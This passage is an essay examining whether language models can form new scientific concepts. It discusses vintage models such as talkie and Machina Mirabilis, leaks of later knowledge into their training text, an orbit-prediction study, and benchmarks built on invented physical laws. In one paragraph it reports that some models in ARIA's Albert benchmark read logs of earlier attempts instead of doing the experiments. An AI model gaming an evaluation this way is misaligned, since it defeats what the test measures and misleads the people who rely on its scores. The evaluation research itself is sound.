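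This is weak evidence about models trained on text. Claude could see images and search the web, and a person had suggested looking for similar pictures. The checks were done in the same session that produced the hypothesis, and nobody has independently repeated them. Farmer claims only that one such case is enough to refute the thesis that abduction always requires a body. He proposes a benchmark of thirty diagrams, including decoys that look alike but differ mathematically, but has not yet reported results.

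Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may also be an identity abduction, because it treats two kinds of mass as one. It seems to meet Farmer's conditions, since Einstein matched acceleration with a gravitational field decades before the test with light in a tower. But only an experiment could settle whether gravity and acceleration affect light in the same way, whereas algebra can settle whether two calculations are the same. Farmer also says his framework does not cover hypotheses about causes and mechanisms. His reply shows how someone without a body could notice the likeness between gravity and acceleration, but that was only the first part of Einstein's step.

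### Whether error must have a physical cost

Balani and Panda's own counterexample is Planck's proposal that energy comes in portions, since his reasoning did not depend on imagining how a body feels. It works well against the view that every scientific jump needs bodily simulation, but it is a worse example of a jump made without data. Balani and Panda say that there was no dataset to compress, but also that Planck's formula already fitted the measurements. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, class that formula as one that physicists fitted to data before they had principles to explain it.

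Balani and Panda then argue that a system can generate a new axiom only if some internal physical penalty grows with its error, making a bad rule increasingly hard to keep. Language models lack such a penalty, since a chip uses the same energy to produce a false sentence as a true one. They also show that how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over possible next words depends only on its weights, its settings and the text so far, not on whether the answer is true. In tests they cite, that spread hardly changed between easy and hard questions, while the largest model's accuracy fell from 100 to 17 per cent.

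None of this separates models from people. The truth of a belief can't affect a person's brain either until some consequence of it reaches them. The infinite energy that Balani and Panda think troubled Planck was a result on paper, not something he observed. The tests they cite show that models were too confident on hard questions, which is a fault that people often share.

Balani and Panda's other historical example counts against their argument. Ludwig Boltzmann defended the existence of atoms for decades against influential critics, and they stress that this harmed him personally and professionally. But Boltzmann was right, so the harm came from holding a true belief.

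A weaker and more plausible claim is that a reasoner needs something that makes it change a rule when the rule leads to trouble. This does not have to be a physical penalty. During training, a wrong answer changes the model's weights. During use, the model continues from text that can include a contradiction it has written or an error message from a proof checker. In the test by Shi and colleagues, the three commercial models dropped their default answer almost every time, although keeping it would have used no extra energy.

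Balani and Panda limit their claim to the physical sciences and say what would count against it. They predict, for instance, that hardware whose energy use rises with its errors should form better hypotheses than ordinary hardware as problems become more complicated, so a failure to do so would count against the claim. They have not tested this prediction.

### Giving a model a simulator

Zahavy suggests models trained on text need to be combined with world models, which are programs that predict how a scene will change. He does not think ordinary video generators are enough, since they show an apple falling only because apples usually fall in their training videos. He prefers systems such as Google's Genie, which let a user act inside the generated scene. He says a system would have to be able to cut the elevator's cable to repeat Einstein's thought experiment.

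Nwadike and colleagues make a more modest proposal, in which a language model working on a question would write a description of a scene and send it to a video generator. The model would then continue reasoning with the resulting short clip as part of its input. Developers would train the model by rewarding correct final answers, perhaps with a small penalty for each clip so that it asks for one only when it helps. Nwadike and colleagues have not built this, and they say the main obstacle is a lack of suitable questions to train on.

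One of their examples comes from a test called SimpleBench. A juggler throws a blue ball one metre into the air and a purple ball two metres, and then carefully climbs a tall ladder with a balloon on her head. The question asked is where the purple ball is now, relative to the blue one. They are at the same height, because even the purple ball comes back down after about 1.3 seconds, long before she reaches the top. A model that treats this as a question about heights and speeds may miss that, while a video of the scene would make it obvious.

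A video generator could help here for the reason Mach would have given. It learned from film, so it may contain experience that people never put into words. On the argument view, that experience supplies more premises. But those premises come from scenes that cameras have recorded, and relativity concerns conditions that no camera had recorded. A generator that learned from ordinary film would show passengers on Einstein's train seeing both flashes of lightning at once, or whatever else looked natural. If programmers build the laws of physics into a simulator instead, it can show only what follows from the laws they chose.

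Nwadike and colleagues accept that a clip is a hypothesis, not evidence, and that some video generators are still poor at physics. They think the main advantage is that other people can watch the clip and look for mistakes, which nobody could do with the pictures in Einstein's head. That would help if the mistake were visible. Einstein's assumption of flat space, which halved his 1911 prediction, would not have been visible, because a clip of the chest looks the same with or without it.

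### Choosing what to work on

Zahavy treats the jump as a single ability that every science needs, with formal systems taking the place of the physical world in mathematics. By contrast, Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, describes four routes to new mathematical ideas and leaves open whether each is abduction. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls Zahavy's limit debatable because Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes hypotheses, has made predictions that researchers later confirmed in the laboratory. Zahavy could accept these hypotheses because they did not replace the basic principles of a science, but his claim would then cover only a rare kind of abduction.

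Shalyt and colleagues focus on this rare kind. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, such as a weather forecast; new equations, such as Kepler's laws; and new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as general relativity. AI has contributed to the first two, but in July 2026 they found no example of it contributing to the third. The results from that autumn do not change this for physics.

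Yet they think models lack judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, not creativity. "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space," they write. Judging an idea means estimating how hard it will be to work out, whether it will be useful and whether anyone can test it. Good physicists develop a feel for this but rarely write it down, so the training text contains little of it. This is a better version of the claim that text leaves something out. It concerns the unwritten experience of doing research, which is closer to the dyer's skill than to the feeling of falling.

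They also worry that training pushes models towards the consensus of a field, whereas Einstein held on to an unpopular idea for years. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis three months later shows that a model can go against expert opinion when it has a proof. Physicists often have no such check for a long time. Einstein spent eight years on a theory of gravity that almost nobody had asked for, and had to decide to continue without knowing whether the equivalence principle was true.

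To train this judgement, Shalyt and colleagues suggest letting models propose provisional axioms, derive the consequences with algebra software and discard the axioms that lead to contradictions or conflict with data. This would check principles roughly as a proof checker checks proofs, but less reliably, because a theory can be consistent and still be false, as Ritz's emission theory was. They also suggest training models on many kinds of physical measurements at once, hoping that predicting both the paths of planets and the bending of light would push a model towards a theory that covers both. Einstein's route was different, because he had no measurements of the bending of light when he developed general relativity.

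Finally, they allow that the obstacle may lie in physics. Perhaps no simple, testable theory remains, in which case neither people nor models will find the next general relativity. They suggest finding out by giving models artificial worlds with hidden laws, where a simple theory certainly exists.

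## Tests that keep a known discovery out of the training text

Researchers can test a model on a past discovery instead of an invented world. They train the model only on text written before the discovery and see whether it makes the discovery too. They call such a model a vintage model. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested a test of this kind at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, Hassabis would end the training text at 1911 and see whether the model arrives at general relativity.

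The cutoff date of the training text determines which steps of a discovery are tested. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, the equivalence principle and a first calculation of how far the sun bends starlight, and Riemann's geometry had been in print since 1868. A model trained on all this would still need to realise that gravity curves space and then find the equations, which took Einstein another four years. But it would not need to come up with the equivalence principle, the step that Zahavy thinks a language model cannot take. To test that step, the text would have to stop before Einstein's 1907 review.

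### The Einstein Test

In May 2026 David Benrimoh of McGill University, the computer scientist David Harel and three colleagues turned the idea into a procedure they call the Einstein Test. After the developers hand over their system, a committee chooses a breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that preceded it, which the system may train on and consult. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time could not solve. If the system asks for an experiment that people could have done then, a team of experts supplies the result. The system passes if it reaches a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

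Benrimoh and Harel's group warn that the description of the problem must not steer the system towards the answer, but their own example for special relativity does. They suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this before 1905, when Einstein deduced it from his postulates, so the question gives away part of the answer.

The experts could also help too much. Astronomers in 1911 already knew how to photograph stars near an eclipsed sun, so under the rules a system working on general relativity could ask how far starlight bends and get a figure that Einstein did not have until 1919, more than three years after he finished his theory.

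### A model that stops at 1900

The independent researcher Michael Hla had already tried a simpler version by himself. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis, which has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, hoping it would come up with quantum mechanics or relativity. His prompts described experiments that the older physics could not explain, and some also described situations Einstein had imagined, including the light beam, the train and the elevator, which for Einstein was a closed chest in space.

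One of the experiments concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. 张 reports that one of the model's answers was that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. That sounds much like Einstein's 1905 proposal that light delivers its energy in separate portions. But the model mostly failed, imitating the wording of old physics books without capturing how the phenomena were connected.

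Even the good answer falls well short of Einstein's. He said that the size of a portion depends on the colour of the light. Freeing an electron from sodium takes about 2.3 electronvolts (a small unit of energy). A portion of violet light carries about 3.1 and a portion of red light about 1.8, so faint violet light frees electrons and red light doesn't, however bright it is. The phrase "independent pulses" doesn't mention colour and can't be used to predict any of this. The model may not have come up with the phrase itself, either. In the late 1890s the physicist George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the ether. A model that had read about this could have applied the description to light, which would still be an inference of sorts, but a much smaller one than Einstein's.

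Hla himself distrusts the successes. He used a modern model as judge, and because it already knows that light comes in portions, it may read that idea into a vague sentence. The prompts also point the model being tested to the right question, whereas physicists in 1900 knew of many oddities and had not been told which ones would overturn a theory.

Newton's mechanics already implies that the man in the elevator prompt cannot find out by dropping things whether he is accelerating, so a model can say that much without any new idea. The answer would be impressive only if the model also claimed, without being asked, that he cannot find out using light or clocks either.

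Failures are also hard to interpret. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many as Hla used. If a model can't reliably solve an ordinary problem in the physics of 1899, its failure to come up with the physics of 1905 is weak evidence about whether language models can form new concepts.

### A model that stops at 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger attempt, talkie, in *Introducing talkie*. The model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 because American copyright had expired on everything older. Since the training text covers relativity, they suggest testing talkie on later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Alan Turing's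 theory of computing machines of 1936.

So far Levine and colleagues have reported a more modest test, of whether talkie can learn to program. They showed it a few short functions in Python, a modern programming language, and then gave it 100 tries at writing a new one. It did far worse than a model trained on the web, which contains many programs, and every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "cab" becomes "hfg". Talkie wrote the function that decodes it by copying the first function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

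They think this shows that talkie grasps inverse functions. That seems right, but people have used such ciphers since Julius Caesar, and any old book on codes explains how to read them by shifting the letters back. So talkie combined notation from the prompt with an idea from its training text, much as the model that named City 50337 combined new distances with the geography it already knew.

They also trained a twin of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on modern web pages. The twin did better on average, even on questions that someone in 1930 could have answered, though the two were close in understanding language and handling numbers. One likely reason is that software has to transcribe pages from 1930 from scans, and it makes many mistakes. A model trained on such transcriptions learned 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on texts that people had typed out.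 Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer AI transcription software is more accurate, but it tends to insert modern facts.

Talkie therefore knows much less than current models do, even about the past. *Chronologic* (September 2026) tests how well models represent earlier periods. On its knowledge questions, the version of talkie trained for conversation scored 22.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Talkie did best in the part that measured how much probability a model assigns to answers in the style of the period, so it has learned how people wrote in 1930 better than what they knew.

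Levine and colleagues planned to release a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026, but *Chronologic* was still testing the 13-billion-parameter version that September. Levine's team estimates that it can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. That would be a big improvement, but the models that proved theorems in 2026 are much stronger.

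### Leaks

Old text is also hard to keep free of later facts. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters answered Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts get in when a library has the wrong date for a modern document, or when an old book comes with a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues had written a program to filter these out, but it missed some.

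Later knowledge can also leak in during the second stage of training. To train talkie for conversation, its developers avoided modern chat logs and used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers, and talkie also practised on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote numbered lists like those on a modern website. If a grader can pass on a modern layout, it might also pass on a preference for ideas that later turned out to be true, though nobody has shown that it does.

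To look for leaks, researchers calculate how improbable short descriptions of events from different years are under a model. For nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature, the improbability under talkie rose after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) adds direct questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model trained on text up to 1913 correctly answers a question about 1950, later text has leaked into its training data. A correct answer about 1850 doesn't rule out a leak, since it could come from a modern history book in the training data.

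In *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model whose text ends at 1840, the model's surprise rises gradually and starts rising before the cutoff date. Much of the model's text consists of court chronicles, which stop at 1820 because officials did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. People usually write about a year only later, so a vintage model knows least about the years just before its cutoff. Physics journals cover new work faster than court historians covered a reign, but textbooks do not, and a model meant to repeat Einstein's work of 1905 most needs the physics of the 1890s. Some of that physics may also be missing from talkie's text because Lorentz and Planck published mainly in German, Dutch and French, and most of the text is English.

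These checks detect leaked events much better than leaked ideas. One footnote explaining the equivalence principle would hardly change a model's average surprisal over thousands of battles and elections, yet it could spoil a test about gravity. The builders can also search the training text for the idea itself, but they will find only the wordings they think to search for.

### Predicting orbits without finding the force

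One way to rule out leaked text is to train a model on data other than text. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network of the kind used for language models on simulated planets. A program placed planets of various masses around a sun, moved them according to Newton's laws and recorded their positions at regular intervals. The network learned to predict the next position accurately, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

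Johannes Kepler had reached a similar stage in the early seventeenth century, when he could predict where the planets would be without knowing what moved them. Newton then explained Kepler's ellipses by a force that grows with the masses of the two bodies and weakens with the square of their distance. To find out whether the network had made the same step, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to output the force on a planet at each point of an orbit. A network that already represented something like Newton's force should have needed only a few examples to get the rest right, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems.

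They conclude that the network had collected separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. Lack of data does not seem to be the reason, since *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted with 20 billion tokens of orbit data. That study looks for the cause in the network's inductive biases, the kinds of rule it tends to learn when several fit the data, as they do in Goodman's emerald problem.

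Part of the failure may also come from the data. Gravity accelerates all bodies equally, so a light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same orbit, and a network can learn almost nothing from a list of positions about a planet's mass, which the force depends on. This would explain why a network got the size of the force wrong, but not why the formula changes from one sample to the next.

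The result is good evidence that accurate prediction does not automatically bring understanding, but weaker evidence about what models can discover. Nobody asked this network for a law that covers everything, and it could not write out a hypothesis and check it. Newton was also trying to explain more than orbits, since he wanted one law for the moon and for falling bodies on earth. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that his team did not ask whether AI can move from predictions to an understanding of the world, only "have they done it so far?"

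Sendhil Mullainathan, the senior member of the team, makes a similar distinction. According to 张, Mullainathan sees a real conceptual advance in the AI proof that refuted Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, because the proof introduced some new, small abstractions. He adds that the model was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature, which differs from what Einstein did.

### Disguised discoveries and invented laws

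Researchers testing the strongest models cannot remove relativity from their training, but they can disguise it. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms and tests whether a model can solve them. This shows whether the model depends on familiar vocabulary. But the discovery is still in the training text, and a model may recognise it in plain words, as a physicist would recognise the equivalence principle in a story about a man in a lift.

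Invented laws avoid that problem. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds with invented laws, such as gravity that weakens with an unusual power of the distance. A model has to find the laws of motion by experimenting. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, used written descriptions instead. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got five attempts at each of three worlds. In each attempt, the model read ten to twelve everyday observations, proposed rules, restated them precisely, predicted new cases and reviewed its own work. Each step ran in a fresh session containing only the text carried over from earlier steps. Zhang banned words such as "acceleration" and "energy" to keep the models from reciting textbook physics.

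In the simplest world, a steady push produces a steady speed instead of a steady gain in speed, and an object stops as soon as the push ends. The models passed only 6 of 15 attempts, but they found an acceptable set of rules in 11, so the pass rate understates how well they did at discovery. GPT-5.5 got the content right in all five of its attempts but failed three because it wrote its rules in a redundant or disorganised way. Gemini fell back on Newton's law in four of its five attempts, although the observations contradicted it.

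The second world was Aristotle's, where heavy things fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. The models again passed 6 of 15 attempts, four of them by GPT-5.5. They knew this physics well, but mainly as a mistake. Claude predicted that a feather in an emptied chamber would fall straight down, when it should have rejected the empty chamber as impossible. The rules also forbade any mention of the standard answer about feathers and iron balls, and Zhang marked Claude down for writing that it would not silently bring that answer in. That seems harsh, since Kuhn knew Newton's physics well when he worked out what Aristotle had meant.

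No model passed the test in the third world, where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 per cent a second. A weight on a spring that starts out swinging 10 centimetres swings 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds, and a cup's temperature and a top's rate of spin shrink in the same proportion. The models found the complete rule in 7 of 15 attempts. None of their 60 numerical predictions had a quantity changing in the wrong direction, but 23 had it changing by the wrong amount, most often because the models assumed that some hidden energy was running down. A top's energy is proportional to the square of its rate of spin, so if the energy shrinks by 1 per cent a second, the top still has about 60 per cent of its spin after 100 seconds, when it should have 37 per cent.

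This third world comes closest to the difficulty Einstein faced, because the solver has to stop looking for something behind the changes, as he stopped looking for the ether. The models did not do this reliably. Depending on the world, they reported no earlier mistake in 67 to 83 per cent of the attempts that contained one.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) lets models run their own experiments. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes ARIA's system Albert, in which one copy of a model proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiments with simulated instruments. Albert has up to 24 hours in each of five worlds, which cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world follows about five invented rules.

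With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in chemistry and all but one in the causal world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal rule but only two in chemistry. In the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Rowstron and Chadha count the best of three runs and don't penalize false rules. A model with a one in three chance of finding every rule in a single run would have a perfect best-of-three score 70 per cent of the time. But scores had risen a lot within six months.

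There were leaks here too. In early runs, some models read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, so Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate each run. They also worry that if models help write the invented worlds, the rules may be easy for models.

### What would count as a new concept

These tests mainly require new laws, and a new law does not have to contain a new concept. Anyone can state the law of the first parallel world with the words "push", "speed" and "heavier", and textbooks often credit Aristotle with a similar one. ARIA hides the details of its worlds to keep them out of training text, so outsiders cannot tell what concepts the rules require.

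A world that required a new concept might contain balls that look and weigh the same but behave differently, so that the solver has to suppose an invisible property, as Mendel did with his peas. A modern model could do this, but it has read about electric charge and genes, so it would only need to reapply the idea of a hidden property. Success would show that the model can do what working scientists do most of the time, without refuting the claim that the idea itself had to come from people.

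Only a vintage model can refute that claim, because only its training text can lack the concept. One clean success would be enough, since the claim is that models cannot do it at all, but the model would have to produce more than a suggestive phrase. In a test based on Mendel's work, the training text would stop before 1866, and the prompt would give his counts of round and wrinkled seeds. If the model proposed that each plant carries a pair of factors, it should also be able to work out that a third of the plants grown from the round seeds will produce only round seeds. Mendel found that 193 out of 565 did, or 34 per cent.

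To rule out luck, the testers should also ask about puzzles that did not need a new theory. In the nineteenth century, both Uranus and Mercury strayed from their predicted orbits. An undiscovered planet, Neptune, explained the orbit of Uranus without any change to Newton's theory, but explaining Mercury's orbit took general relativity. A model that proposes a new theory of space for both planets has not discovered anything, even though it is right about Mercury.

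Failure is harder to use as evidence. Thousands of physicists read much the same journals as Einstein and did not come up with relativity, so a few failed runs are to be expected. The claim would gain support if a strong vintage model solved the ordinary problems of its period and correctly derived the consequences of Einstein's postulates when given them, but never proposed the postulates itself and failed similarly on many other discoveries, over thousands of runs. Testers could then give it more help in stages, first the puzzling observations and then the imagined elevator, to see where it starts to succeed. Hla's model mostly failed even with the elevator in the prompt, so its results don't show where that point is.

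Mendel's case would be a cleaner test of new concepts than Hassabis's, because the mathematics of curved space was already in print by 1911 and a physicist only had to see that it applied to gravity. But an earlier cutoff leaves less text to train on, and a model trained only on text from before 1866 would have even less than Hla's.
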